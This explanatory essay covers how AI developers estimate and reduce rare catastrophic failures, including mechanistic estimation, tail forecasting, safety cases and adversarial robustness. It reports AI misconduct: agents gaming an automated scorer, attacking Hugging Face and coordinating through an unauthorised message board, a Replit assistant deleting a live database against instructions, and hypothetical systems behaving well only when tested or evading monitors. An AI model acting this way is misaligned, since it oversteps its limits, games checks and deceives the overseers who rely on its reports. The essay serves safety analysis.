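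Developers could in principle train a network by directly lowering such an estimate, which ARC calls mechanistic training. Unlike ordinary training, this could make a dangerous event less likely without any examples of it. As a first demonstration, Wu and colleagues trained a network of width 8 to imitate a random network of width 16. The method worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training, perhaps because it is only guaranteed to be accurate for random networks and the small network became less random as it learned.

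### From random networks to trained ones

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) compares the result to the base case of a proof by induction. Every network starts out random, so a method that works at the start and updates its estimate correctly after each training step would work for every trained network. ARC expects the updating to be much harder than the base case.

Cumulant propagation can drop the higher-order cumulants of a random network because they are almost always small, but training can make a few of them very important. For example, if three features of the input together lead the server assistant to delete the backups, the connection may be visible only in a third-order or higher cumulant. The estimator would need advice about which cumulants to keep, and training would have to update that advice at every step. In 2025 ARC reported substantial progress on networks with one very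 wide hidden layer, where training adjusts only the final weights, but it had not solved even this case.

Methods that describe one layer at a time can also miss that two layers calculate the same thing. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) illustrates this with a network in which one layer calculates a yes-or-no function h(x) and passes the answer on together with x. The next layer calculates h(x) again and outputs 1 if the two answers agree. They always agree, so the correct average output is 1. But if h is so complicated that an estimator can only treat it as a coin flip, the estimator will treat the two answers as separate flips and estimate an average of one half. Trained networks may well repeat or reuse calculations across layers, so ARC concluded in 2024 that an estimator should consider all the layers together.

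If the estimator considers only combinations of activations that real inputs can produce, it can give catastrophe a positive probability only by including some catastrophic input, and finding one may be infeasible. If it also considers impossible combinations, it can make large errors about a network that checks its own calculations for consistency, because it would assign these checks some probability of failing when in fact they always pass. ARC suggested working with summary quantities, such as averages and correlations, without requiring that they fit any actual probability distribution. Cumulant propagation takes this approach.

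Depth also limits these methods. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the squared error grows like (L/n)ᴷ for a network with L hidden layers, which would explain why their algorithms did worse with eight layers than with four. Nobody knows whether a mechanistic method can match sampling on very deep random networks, or on narrow ones when the required error is very small. The inputs in these experiments also follow a simple formula, but no formula exists for the text the server assistant reads.

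The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo* presents a collection of tiny models, with 8 to 1,408 parameters, to show how hard trained networks are to analyze. Each model performs a simple task, and the researchers have spent the most time on those that find the position of the second-largest number in a list.

The smallest model described has 10 parameters and identifies the smaller of two numbers. The difference between its two output scores is a₀x₀ − a₁x₁, where the coefficients a₀ and a₁ take different values in six regions of the input space. In four regions, the coefficients always give the right answer. In the other two, they should be equal but differ by about one part in 2,048. The model is therefore wrong only when the two numbers are almost the same, and a short calculation gives an error rate of about one in 13,000. Random testing would need tens of thousands of runs for similar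 precision.

Checking every region separately soon becomes impossible, because the number of regions grows exponentially with the length of the list. For a model with 32 parameters that handles lists of three numbers, the researchers used approximate symmetries to reduce the work, and their method was roughly as efficient as sampling.

ARC's researchers have not yet produced a mechanistic estimate that matches sampling for a model with 432 parameters, which handles lists of ten numbers with 95.3 percent accuracy. They worked out what 5 of its 16 internal units do, including one that tracks the largest number up to the step before last. They also used the same idea to design a larger model by hand that is 99 percent accurate. But most of the other units have dense connections and no recognisable role, and small approximation errors add up. ARC would regard success on the 432-parameter model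 as a major research breakthrough and has set the problem as a public challenge. A language model with a billion parameters is more than two million times larger than this one, so a method for current AI systems looks very far away.

### Objections to the programme

David Matolcsi, a researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) from late 2023 to early 2025, left doubting that its plan could work. ARC itself recommends his criticisms in *Obstacles in ARC's research agenda*. He mainly doubts that anyone can find the explanations the plan needs. ARC believes that every surprising mathematical fact has a reasonably short explanation in a suitable formal language. Matolcsi finds this dubious and points out that mathematicians have used heuristic arguments for a very long time without anyone creating such a language.

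Some facts about a trained network also have no explanation inside it. A language model continues "Barack" with "Obama" because the two words usually appear together in its training text, and the reasons for that lie in American history. Anyone explaining the model has to accept some facts like this as given. But if they also accept as given that the model behaves well whenever asked, they will miss a model that is only pretending. Matolcsi saw no clear way to decide which facts to accept.

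He also worried that a search for the best explanation could waste effort. If a model has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but not that gravity explains both, the search might spend its time rediscovering Newton's theory and run out of time before it reached anything dangerous. Explanations that refer to goals raise a similar problem. "The assistant is competent and is trying to make the backup monitor show that all is well" is true both of an assistant that maintains the backups and of one that tampers with the monitor.

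A separate concern is that an estimator makes many small approximations, and a one-in-a-trillion probability of catastrophe could be lost among their much larger individual errors. This doesn't always happen. On random networks, the algorithm remained useful at probabilities far too low to estimate by sampling, but those networks had no hidden structure to overlook. Matolcsi considers Wu and Hilton's language model experiment a negative but inconclusive result for ARC, because the method inspired by ARC's ideas performed worse than the baseline.

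ARC accepted much of this at the time. One of its researchers agreed that the task was daunting, and that no realistic application could avoid facts like "Obama" following "Barack", because realistic models learn from real data. But by 2026 ARC aimed to explain everything about a system that is purely a computation, such as two networks playing chess. For instance, an estimator should be able to calculate how much losing a queen reduces a player's chance of winning, without taking the queen's value as given. The explanation only has to describe the structure that training put into the network, and the estimator can calculate less important details if it has more time. ARC therefore thinks it no longer has to decide in advance what needs explaining.

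For models that learn from real data, ARC would take as given the simplest set of facts about the data from which it can derive the model's behaviour. That "Obama" follows "Barack" is a simple fact that takes up a tiny part of the model. The claim that the model always behaves well is about as complicated as the model itself, so a search for simple facts would not select it. This approach is reasonable in principle, but ARC has not tested it and does not plan to until it can explain networks in purely computational settings, such as the model with 432 parameters. It cannot yet explain that model well enough to match sampling. ARC acknowledges that the new approach makes the earlier steps more ambitious.

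According to Matolcsi, ARC's researchers usually gave their ambitious plan a 10 to 20 percent chance of success. He agreed that such odds would clearly justify the work, but his own estimate was much lower. He thought it more likely that the research would produce a useful practical technique along the way.

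## Measuring and reducing risk without a guarantee

AI developers measure the risk of catastrophe as well as they can and reduce it with several imperfect safeguards, rather than wait for a research programme that its own staff give a 10 to 20 percent chance of success. Some researchers think this approach is right in any case, because they consider a worst-case guarantee unattainable or unnecessary.

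### The case against aiming for a guarantee

An early reader objected to Christiano's conditions because a system can be safe even if nobody can show that it is. The reader also explained why the search for a guarantee might never end. Christiano wanted to start from conditions strong enough to ensure a good outcome, and to weaken them only if researchers found a fundamental reason why no method could meet them. But such a reason may exist without anyone finding it. Experiments suggest which problems are hard but rarely prove that a problem is impossible, and the reader doubted that abstract reasoning about AI would do much better. The reader was not very confident about this, because conceptual work has occasionally been very important.

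The reader also saw no clear path from current research to the kind of robust agent Christiano had in mind, even if every open problem in adversarial training, interpretability and verification were solved. Later results give this doubt some support. Redwood's contractors could still beat its filter after three rounds of retraining, and ARC cannot yet explain a network with 432 parameters well enough to match sampling.

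Asking for a guarantee means assuming that whatever can go wrong will go wrong. Another safety researcher argued that people make this assumption for several reasons and often confuse them. One reason is that there may be an opponent. An AI that wants to get a harmful plan past ten human reviewers will look for one whose flaw they will miss, so it does not help that harmful plans are rare among all possible plans. Training is different because it is not aimed at producing a harmful system. Most of the systems it could produce may still be harmful, but the risk depends on the proportion. If half of them are safe, developers have an even chance of getting a safe one.

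Cryptographers assume the worst case, in which an eavesdropper reads every message. This is usually false, but a method that works under that assumption also works in easier conditions. Others assume the worst because many things could go wrong. If a hundred independent failures each have a 1 percent chance of happening, the chance of at least one is 63 percent. People also tend to be too optimistic about their plans.

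A further reason concerns where effort does the most good. Suppose the chance of avoiding catastrophe is

P = 1/(1 + e^(−z)),

where z is the progress researchers have made minus the difficulty of the problem. A little more progress raises P in proportion to P(1 − P), which is 0.25 when P is 50 percent but only about 0.01 when P is 1 or 99 percent. The same work is therefore about 25 times more valuable when the outcome is in the balance. This gives optimists a reason to prepare for a harder problem than they expect, but it gives pessimists a reason to prepare for an easier one.

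These distinctions affect how much weight a far-fetched scenario deserves. A company whose server assistant faces a determined intruder has to take seriously the possibility of an elaborate forged log, because the intruder will choose that attack if it works. If the only concern is that training might happen to produce a bad system, an improbable scenario deserves little weight.

A researcher who wrote a doctoral thesis on worst-case assumptions replied that most of them make the problem impossible. In machine learning, the "no free lunch" theorem implies that no method learns well in every possible world, so a learner has to assume something about its own world. The researcher expected that even a fairly restricted attacker would defeat any language model that kept good accuracy, at least with the techniques then available, but was more hopeful that assumptions based on experiments would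 still hold for much more capable systems.

Someone else answered that the right goal may be achievable even in the worst case. No learner can always predict correctly, but some can guarantee low regret, and never deliberately harming people might be a similarly modest goal. This answer fits Christiano's distinction between benign and malign failures, and it weakens the claim of impossibility. But nobody has shown that the modest goal is feasible for a large network. Experimental findings are also least likely to carry over when the opponent is an AI, because it could behave well in the experiments.

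Quantiles, such as the risk level that only one query in a million exceeds, fall between the average and the worst case. Engineers who run large computer services already measure delays this way. Developers can estimate a quantile from data without a proof about every input, but they need some way to extrapolate if their test is too small to contain the rare queries.

### Forecasting from the tail

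Extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample, is one way to extrapolate. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* applies it to queries that might make a language model misbehave. Because the model picks its words at random, the same query can produce a harmful answer on one attempt in 10,000 and a refusal on all the others. The paper calls the chance of a harmful answer the query's elicitation probability, p. This is more informative than a single pass or fail because it distinguishes queries that almost never produce a harmful answer from those that sometimes do.

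The method converts each p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises with p. If ψₙ is the score that only one query in n exceeds, then for many distributions the highest scores approximately satisfy

ln(1/n) = aψₙ + b.

Developers fit a and b to the ten highest scores in a test and extend the line to the number of queries they expect in use.

Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, only one in 100 has an elicitation probability above 10⁻⁸, and only one in 1,000 has a probability above 10⁻⁴. The exponent halves when the number of queries grows tenfold. If it keeps halving, as the fitted line predicts, the worst of 10,000 queries should have a probability of about 10⁻², and the worst of 100,000 about 10⁻¹. Some query in use could therefore make a model that passed the whole test misbehave one time in ten.

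The team tested this method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, and on multiple-choice questions about actions such as seeking power. It extrapolated from samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to sets up to about a thousand times larger. The table compares the method's average errors with those of a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. The errors are in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means a factor of ten.

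| Forecast | Tail method | Bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability, dangerous substances | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a threshold, dangerous substances | 0.76–0.84 | 3.31–4.04 |
| Chance of at least one harmful answer, from 1,000 queries | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Share of system prompts that lead to a misaligned choice | 1.05 | 4.10 |

An error of 1.7 is a factor of about 50, but 72 percent of the forecasts of the highest probability were within a factor of ten, so a minority must have been very far off. The tail method's forecasts were too low 34 percent of the time, so they are not an upper bound on risk, though they could help developers decide which failures to fix first.

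Most of these experiments also measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence or keyword, which takes little compute but misses harmful answers that are worded differently. Models in use receive billions of queries, far more than the team could simulate. The team expects the same line to extend that far but has not tested this. The forecast can go beyond the 3/n limit only because it assumes a shape for the unobserved part of the tail.

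### Making rare failures common enough to count

Measuring elicitation probabilities for whole answers normally takes many samples. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to five models and showed that checking one answer per request can miss most of the requests a model will sometimes answer harmfully. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose its most likely words, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6 percent of the requests. When it sampled its words at random and answered each request 10,000 times, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74 percent of them.

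To find such answers faster, the team makes an unsafe version of the model by adding a fixed pattern to its activations. The team samples answers from this version, and a second model judges which are harmful. Importance sampling then corrects the estimate, as in Wu and Hilton's experiment, except that the input is fixed and only the answers vary. The team has to tune how much the unsafe version differs from the original, because a very different model mostly produces answers that the original would almost never give.

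The estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but required 10 to 20 times fewer samples. For example, 500 samples were enough to estimate a probability of about one in 10,000. With ordinary sampling, 500 answers would have only a 5 percent chance of including a harmful one.

Small changes in wording greatly changed the estimated risk. For one offensive request, the estimated probability that the model Phi-4 would comply was about five in a trillion, but for an ordinary paraphrase it was 1.5 in a thousand. Angell and colleagues could still use a sample of 30 percent of the paraphrases to predict the worst risk among the rest. But they split the paraphrases at random, so they did not test the method on new kinds of request. Their method also requires access to the model's weights and relies on a judge that makes mistakes. They acknowledge that a sufficiently capable misaligned system could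 produce harmful outputs that the judge doesn't recognise.

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* describes a method for measuring how often a model behaves in extreme ways, using only its replies. The method starts with random prompts, keeps those with the most severe results, makes variations of them and repeats the process. If each of six stages keeps the worst tenth, the last group represents one prompt in a million. The researchers used as few as 200 evaluations to measure how often models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, produce extremely long answers. The prompts are artificial, so the probabilities help to compare models but do not predict how often the behaviour will occur in use.

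This search works because a long answer is a step towards a very long one. A catastrophe may have no such intermediate steps. If the server assistant behaves perfectly until it destroys the records, no earlier test result is more severe than another, so the results can't guide the search.

### When the tests miss a kind of failure

A line fitted to the worst test results can predict rarer failures only if they belong to the same tail. *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) analyses mathematically what happens when they do not. The tail method usually forecasts too much risk, which is the safer error, but it can forecast too little if the test set happens to contain no examples of a rare and severe kind of failure.

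They addressed this by changing the model so that its failures became easier to forecast. They repeatedly split a pool of tasks at random into a small test set and a larger set that represented real use. They used the smaller set to forecast the worst results in the larger one, then adjusted the model to reduce the forecast error. On its own, this often made the model more predictable by making it worse, so they blocked any adjustment that would raise the risk on a task.

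In one experiment, a small language model had to keep a password secret. Most of the attacks were moderately difficult, and a few were far more effective. The training reduced the squared forecast error about 60-fold for passwords the model had not seen in training, compared with less than 20-fold for the alternatives. Both this training and ordinary training against the attacks made the worst leak far less likely, but this training changed the model's other behaviour much less.

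In another experiment, an agent moved around grids, about 0.15 percent of which were full of traps. A typical test set had an 86 percent chance of containing none of these grids, while the larger set had about a 95 percent chance of containing at least one. Training reduced the agent's worst shortfall by more than two thirds. Its forecasts improved about as much as they did with ordinary training, but improved much more once the team also applied a simple correction.

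Schwarzer and Niekum point out that these are small experiments with artificial failures. The training pools also contained the rare kind of failure, though most of the small test sets did not. The method can therefore make a known kind of failure more predictable, but a developer needs some idea of what a failure is before adding it to the pool.

A system that behaves differently under test causes a more serious problem. Suppose the server assistant destroys the records only when it is sure that nobody is testing it. Its test scores could fit a line perfectly and predict almost no risk after a billion commands, because the line describes only how the assistant behaves in tests. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* assumes that queries in testing and in use come from the same distribution, and leaves changes in that distribution to later work. Replaying commands from real use would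 help only if the assistant could not tell them from live ones.

Unexpected failures also occur without deliberate concealment. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model for long-running tasks that failed during limited internal use in ways the company's existing evaluations had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new evaluations from the failures, improved the model's training and monitoring, and then restored limited access. The company regards this as evidence for iterative deployment, which means releasing systems gradually and learning from their failures. This approach is sensible as long as people can recover from each failure, a condition close to Christiano's low-stakes assumption. It cannot by itself handle an irreversible first failure.

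### Safety cases

A safety case combines different kinds of evidence. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries used them long before AI developers did. A safety case for the server assistant might claim that the chance of losing all the records within a year is acceptably small, and support this with tests of the assistant, evidence that a monitor stops suspicious commands, and an inspection of backups that the assistant cannot reach.

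In 1993, Butler and Finelli, and separately Littlewood and Strigini, showed that testing cannot establish the ultra-low failure rates that life-critical software needs. If an aircraft's control software may fail at most once in a billion hours, then by the 3/n rule, demonstrating this would take about 340,000 years of testing without a failure, or 340 years with a thousand copies running at once.

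Engineers write conventional control software to a specification and can inspect what each part does. A learned network provides much less evidence of this kind, so the argument for its safety has to rely more on tests and on safeguards around it.

Suppose the server assistant has a one in a thousand chance of trying to destroy the records in a given year, the monitor misses one attempt in a hundred, and the separate backups fail one time in a hundred. The risk of losing everything that year is one in ten million if these failures are independent, but one in a thousand if the assistant acts only after finding a way around both safeguards. Anyone who multiplies the three figures in a safety case has to explain why the assistant will not wait until it can get around both.

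Anthropic has sketched hypothetical safety cases for when developers cannot rule out that a model could cause a catastrophe, deliberately do badly on tests of its abilities, or undermine monitoring. This is the right situation to plan for, because when a model might be failing on purpose, a poor result on a test of dangerous abilities is weak evidence that it lacks them.

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. In such a run, a leading model learns from rewards for completing tasks. Ideally the documentation would amount to a safety case, which OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star". OpenAI recognises that a safety case for an AI model is hard to make as rigorous as one in aviation or nuclear power, because each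 level of capability brings new complexity.

The guidelines cover alignment training, containment and monitoring, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. Under the guidelines, developers should avoid rewarding models for cheating on tasks, and should have AI agents attack the isolated environments where training takes place. They should keep records that nobody can alter, and run a live monitor that can pause a model before it does harm. They should also track how often models recognise that they are being tested, and set levels at which this blocks further progress. Tracking this addresses the main weakness of forecasts from test results, but it works only if developers can detect when a model recognises a test. The guidelines apply to training, not to the use of finished models.

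The commentator thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, was unsure whether the full set of measures would be enough but thought it would greatly improve on current practice. By November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, and again before public release. It trains frontier models without live internet access and uses several layers of protection. It learned not to rely on isolation alone in July, when its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face.

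Outside checks found weaknesses in these layers. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the safety organisations METR and Redwood Research found several vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system in a pilot review. Agents could have used one of them to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the reviewers it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. A flaw like this can undermine a safety case even if every other figure in it is correct, because estimates of how often agents misbehave may also come from the monitor.

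InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman have since proposed common standards for the industry. Companies would demonstrate adequate safeguards before their models pass set levels of capability. The criteria for the first level would focus on whether people can monitor the models, which OpenAI has found harder as capabilities grow. The proposal does not settle how to enforce the limits or what role governments would play.

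## Whether more capable systems avoid catastrophe by themselves

Developers would need fewer safeguards if more capable systems avoided catastrophe by themselves. Many failures come from incompetence, and these will probably become rarer as systems improve. But worst-case behaviour may improve more slowly than average behaviour, and a more capable system can do more damage if it works towards a harmful result.

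### Competence and intent

A worst-case guarantee concerns capability as much as alignment. A server assistant that wants only what the company wants can still destroy the company's records if it doesn't foresee what a command will do. A useful guarantee also requires the assistant to do its job, which takes skill. But the same skill that prevents benign failures like this one can also be used in a malign failure. For example, an assistant that can find every copy of the records to protect them can also find every copy to destroy them.

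| | Aims at what people want | Applies its abilities towards a harmful result |
|---|---|---|
| Competent | Does the job and avoids the disasters it can foresee | Malign failure: finds and destroys every backup and gets past the monitor |
| Not competent | Benign failure: confuses two server names and erases the records | Usually fails or gets caught, but may still do damage |

Greater competence moves a system from the bottom row to the top, but not from the right-hand column to the left.

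Suppose the assistant is considering a command that would cause a catastrophe. Let u be the chance that it does not recognise the danger, in which case it goes ahead. Let w be the chance that it goes ahead even after recognising the danger. The chance of catastrophe is then

u + (1 − u)w.

If u is one in a hundred and w is one in a thousand, this chance is about 1.1 percent. If greater capability lowers u to one in a million, the chance falls to about 0.1 percent, and better foresight can hardly lower it further. But more capable systems may also face such commands more often, because people give them wider permissions. If u falls tenfold but the assistant faces ten times as many dangerous commands, the risk from poor foresight stays the same.

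Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, mention a Replit AI assistant that deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it. It can be hard to tell from the outside whether such an assistant misunderstood what its command would do or understood and went ahead anyway.

### Reasons to expect reliability

A reader of Christiano's 2016 essay on catastrophes suggested that even a system of modest ability would know enough to avoid catastrophe in practice, as long as it was corrigible, meaning that it accepted correction. The reader supported research on stronger guarantees, but thought it could be fine to aim for corrigibility alone if those guarantees proved too hard or too costly. This is persuasive for obvious catastrophes, because it takes little skill to see that nobody should erase the only copy of a company's records without asking.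 It is less persuasive when an attacker has disguised the danger, or when the danger is otherwise hard to see, as when two assistants each delete one of the last two backups.

Customers also pay for reliability, which gives companies a strong reason to provide it, but customers can reward only the reliability they notice. If an assistant issues 10,000 commands a day and one command in a billion is catastrophic, a company would expect to wait about 270 years for a catastrophe. It could not tell this assistant from one ten times safer. Customers also accept imperfect products when a person checks the output. Rabanser and colleagues point out that this is why coding assistants became widely used despite their imperfect reliability. Commercial pressure should therefore lead companies to remove common failures, but it gives them much less reason to remove failures that most customers will never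 see.

In *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*, FAR.AI concedes that greater capability often improves robustness. For example, image classifiers withstand attacks better if developers first train them on other data. FAR.AI also considers it plausible that current systems are vulnerable because they are not yet truly intelligent, and that the problem will largely disappear once they are.

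The paper's main counterargument is that accuracy and robustness can conflict, as they do when developers train image classifiers to be easier to certify. In 2023, a leading method with certificates reached 77.8 percent accuracy on a standard image test under very small changes to the images, while the best ordinary accuracy was 91.0 percent. The most capable systems at any time may therefore be among the more vulnerable, because their developers have not given up accuracy for robustness.

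In 2023, FAR.AI estimated a 20 percent chance that researchers would solve robustness before AI transforms society, a 45 percent chance that they would solve it afterwards, and a 35 percent chance that they never would. It counted robustness as solved if nobody could practically exploit AI systems to cause a catastrophe, even if smaller exploits remained. The estimates are subjective, and AI has changed a great deal since then.

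FAR.AI worries most about the models that help to train or check a more powerful system. If the powerful system earns rewards for outputs that a helper model approves, training may teach it to exploit the helper's mistakes. Making the powerful system more capable then worsens this problem unless the helper also becomes more robust.

### Superhuman Go programs that lose to weak players

The board game Go is a clear test of whether very high average skill removes exploitable weaknesses. If capability alone produced robustness, it should do so in Go, because the best programs play far better than any person, opponents can make only legal moves, and the whole purpose of training is to resist opponents.

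Wang and colleagues trained an attacking program that won 97 percent of its games against KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program. The attacker loses to human amateurs, but it beats KataGo by getting it to form a ring of stones, which KataGo wrongly judges to be safe, and then capturing the ring. A beginner can easily learn to avoid this mistake.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three repairs in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* KataGo's developer made the first by adding positions from the attack to KataGo's training games. The team made the second by putting KataGo through nine rounds of training against attackers that also kept learning. They made the third by building a new program around a transformer, in case the weakness came from KataGo's type of network. They then trained new attackers against each program. The table shows how often the attackers won. "Search"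 is roughly the number of positions the defending program examines before each move.

| Defending program | Attacker | Search | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original KataGo | Original ring attack | 4,096 | 97% |
| First repair, December 2023 | Retrained ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| First repair, December 2023 | New attack without a ring | 512 | 91% |
| First repair, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
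| Nine rounds of training | Attacker from the last round | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of training | Separately trained ring attack | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of training | Separately trained ring attack | 4,096 | 4% |
| Transformer | Retrained ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

Training against a known attack worked well. After the first repair, KataGo never lost to the original attacker. But it did not learn to avoid the general mistake, and most of the successful new attacks were variations on the ring. Finding new attacks also took much less computation than building the program, less than 5 percent as much for the separately trained attacker in the table. The nine rounds of training used 18 times as much computation to find attacks as to defend against them.

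More search made attacks harder but did not reliably stop them. KataGo needs to search only about 64 positions to play at a superhuman level. With about a thousand times as much search, the May 2024 version still lost more than half its games to the larger ring attack.

These results are strong evidence that superhuman average skill is not enough for robustness, but weaker evidence about general AI systems. KataGo learned mainly by playing against itself, and Tseng and colleagues suspect that this kept it from discovering the weakness. It also cannot read a description of the ring attack and work out a defence, as a language model might. FAR.AI accepts that systems with both general ability and human-level skill could be naturally robust, even if neither is enough alone. Tseng and colleagues think that training against a large enough collection of attacks might fully protect a Go program,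 and suggest other training methods that might find such weaknesses automatically.

### Skill and reliability in language-model agents

Even without an attacker, a model that can often do a difficult task may not do it reliably. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures this with time horizons, which are task lengths based on how long a human expert takes. A model should succeed half the time on tasks at its 50 percent horizon, and 80 percent of the time on tasks at its 80 percent horizon. The tasks mostly involve software, machine learning and cybersecurity.

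METR's first estimates of Claude Opus 4.5's time horizons, published in late 2025, were 4 hours 49 minutes at 50 percent success and 27 minutes at 80 percent. The 50 percent horizon was the longest METR had published, but the 80 percent horizon was slightly shorter than the 32 minutes of an earlier model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. In this comparison, the model that did better on long tasks was not more reliable on shorter ones. The estimates are uncertain because METR had too few long tasks. METR (2026) later re-estimated 14 models on a larger set of tasks, and most of the new figures fell within the earlier margins of error.

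METR fits a curve to each model's results, which has the form

P(success) = 1/(1 + (t/h)ᵏ),

where t is the length of the task, h is the 50 percent horizon and k measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The two figures for Opus 4.5 imply a k of about 0.58. If we extend the curve, the 99 percent horizon is about seven seconds. METR does not report 99 percent horizons, because measuring them would take many more and much shorter tasks, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. The seven seconds therefore mainly illustrates how far a 50 percent horizon is from high reliability.

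METR expects horizons at higher levels of reliability to grow at a similar rate to the 50 percent horizon. If so, models become more reliable as they become more capable, but with a delay. On the curve for Opus 4.5, the 80 percent horizon would need 3.4 doublings to reach 4 hours 49 minutes. Failing only once in a million attempts at tasks of this length would take 34 doublings, or more than 11 years at one doubling every four months. Nobody knows whether the curve holds that far out. Failed tasks are also rarely catastrophes, so a model could become safe much sooner or much later than it becomes reliable.

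A model with a 50 percent success rate may still get the same result every time on many individual tasks. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Consistent failures are easier to manage than occasional ones, because a company that knows which tasks the model fails can stop giving it those tasks.

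Rabanser and colleagues measured reliability separately from accuracy in 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They ran each model five times on each of 165 general research tasks and 26 customer-service tasks. One of their measures was consistency, which equals (2p − 1)² for a model that succeeds on a share p of its attempts at a task. A model that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and one that succeeds in four runs out of five scores 0.36.

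Overall reliability improved only slightly over the two years, although accuracy rose a lot. Reliability improved moderately on the customer-service tasks and barely on the research tasks. Models handled technical faults well, but many did worse when the team merely reworded the instructions. Larger models were generally more robust to such changes and better at predicting their own chances of success, but smaller models were often at least as consistent, perhaps because larger ones have more ways to approach a task. Models that reason at length before answering were generally more reliable, but their reliability improved less than their accuracy.

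The newest models broke far fewer of the customer-service rules, such as those against unauthorised changes and incorrect charges, and serious violations were rare. Compliance with rules is more relevant to catastrophe than consistency, because an assistant that makes the same backup in different ways may be perfectly safe. But five runs of each of 26 tasks give only 130 runs. Even if none contained a serious violation, the 3/n rule would give an upper bound of about 2.3 percent on the violation rate, and repeated runs of the same task provide less evidence than independent ones. The study also excluded deliberate attacks and relied on a language model to identify violations.

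### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 while taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym. Their instructions allowed them to solve each task only by using one specified weakness in a program. OpenAI had intended to isolate the agents from each other and from the internet. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents communicated through an unauthorised message board and about 700 of them joined the attack.

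Many of the agents had impossible tasks. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that none of the company's models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. These 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The agents looked for a way to make the automated scorer pass them anyway and hoped to find information about it at Hugging Face. Wijk and colleagues had AI agents classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time. Of these 100, 97 showed interest in the scorer, 89 in solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 21 in helping other agents.

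The reasoning that the agents wrote out as they worked shows that many understood what they were doing. One agent called the attack "arguably unauthorized" but continued to get a solution. A second decided that it should not do unauthorised harm, then went ahead when another agent posted the word "GO". Wijk and colleagues concluded that agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task. Over 90 percent of the 533 agents active on the board at the time still joined the attack. Early reports had suggested that the agents did not understand what they were doing, and Fortune (2026) wrote in July that they might not even have considered it cheating.

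These agents had a high w in the formula. Better foresight would not have been enough to stop them, because they had already recognised the problem. The incident fits the definition of a malign failure, since the agents competently did something harmful, but it does not show that they wanted to cause harm. They caused it as a means of passing a test. When they planned to falsify their records, the reasoning that Wijk and colleagues saw was about deceiving the automated scorer, not people. Some agents refused to take part, and a few acted to stop the transfer of private data.

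The agents also mistakenly believed that the scorer would check how they had obtained their answers. OpenAI's version did not, and most agents already had an answer that would have passed, so the attack gained them nothing. A better-informed agent might have stopped earlier, but it would have been just as willing to attack if the scorer had made the check. Greater capability can correct an agent's mistaken belief about what an attack will achieve without changing its willingness to attack.

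Some of OpenAI's findings suggest that greater capability can raise w. As agents used more reasoning effort, some tried increasingly risky strategies. A training run that contributed to the main model in the attack also rewarded complex forms of cheating, which became more common during the run. But w depends on what developers reward and which safeguards they use. In a later test based on ExploitGym, OpenAI found that models attacked infrastructure over 100 times less often with ChatGPT's normal instructions and surrounding software. Even a 100-fold reduction would leave a 0.5 percent chance if the original chance was 50 percent.

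The incident is weaker evidence about AI systems in general. About 95 percent of the activity came from agents running an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and they worked under reduced safeguards on a test that called for hacking. The investigators did not examine whether the agents would have done something worse, whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, or how it arose in training. Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack, yet the investigators relied heavily on that model to analyse the records and could not rule out that it had misled them.

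### Evidence that would settle the question

Researchers could test whether more capable models are more robust by training new attackers against successive models and comparing the compute needed for a successful attack with the compute used to train the model. In Go, a successful attack often took a few percent of the model's training compute. If that percentage rose steadily as models became more capable, attacks would become impractical. Tseng and colleagues recommend tracking robustness this way in other fields where AI is becoming superhuman.

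To test whether more capable models make fewer mistakes in ordinary use, researchers would need to count serious violations by successive models on the same tasks, with far more runs than in current studies. By the 3/n rule, even showing that the violation rate is below one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 independent runs without a violation, so the trend across models could support a forecast but not a guarantee.

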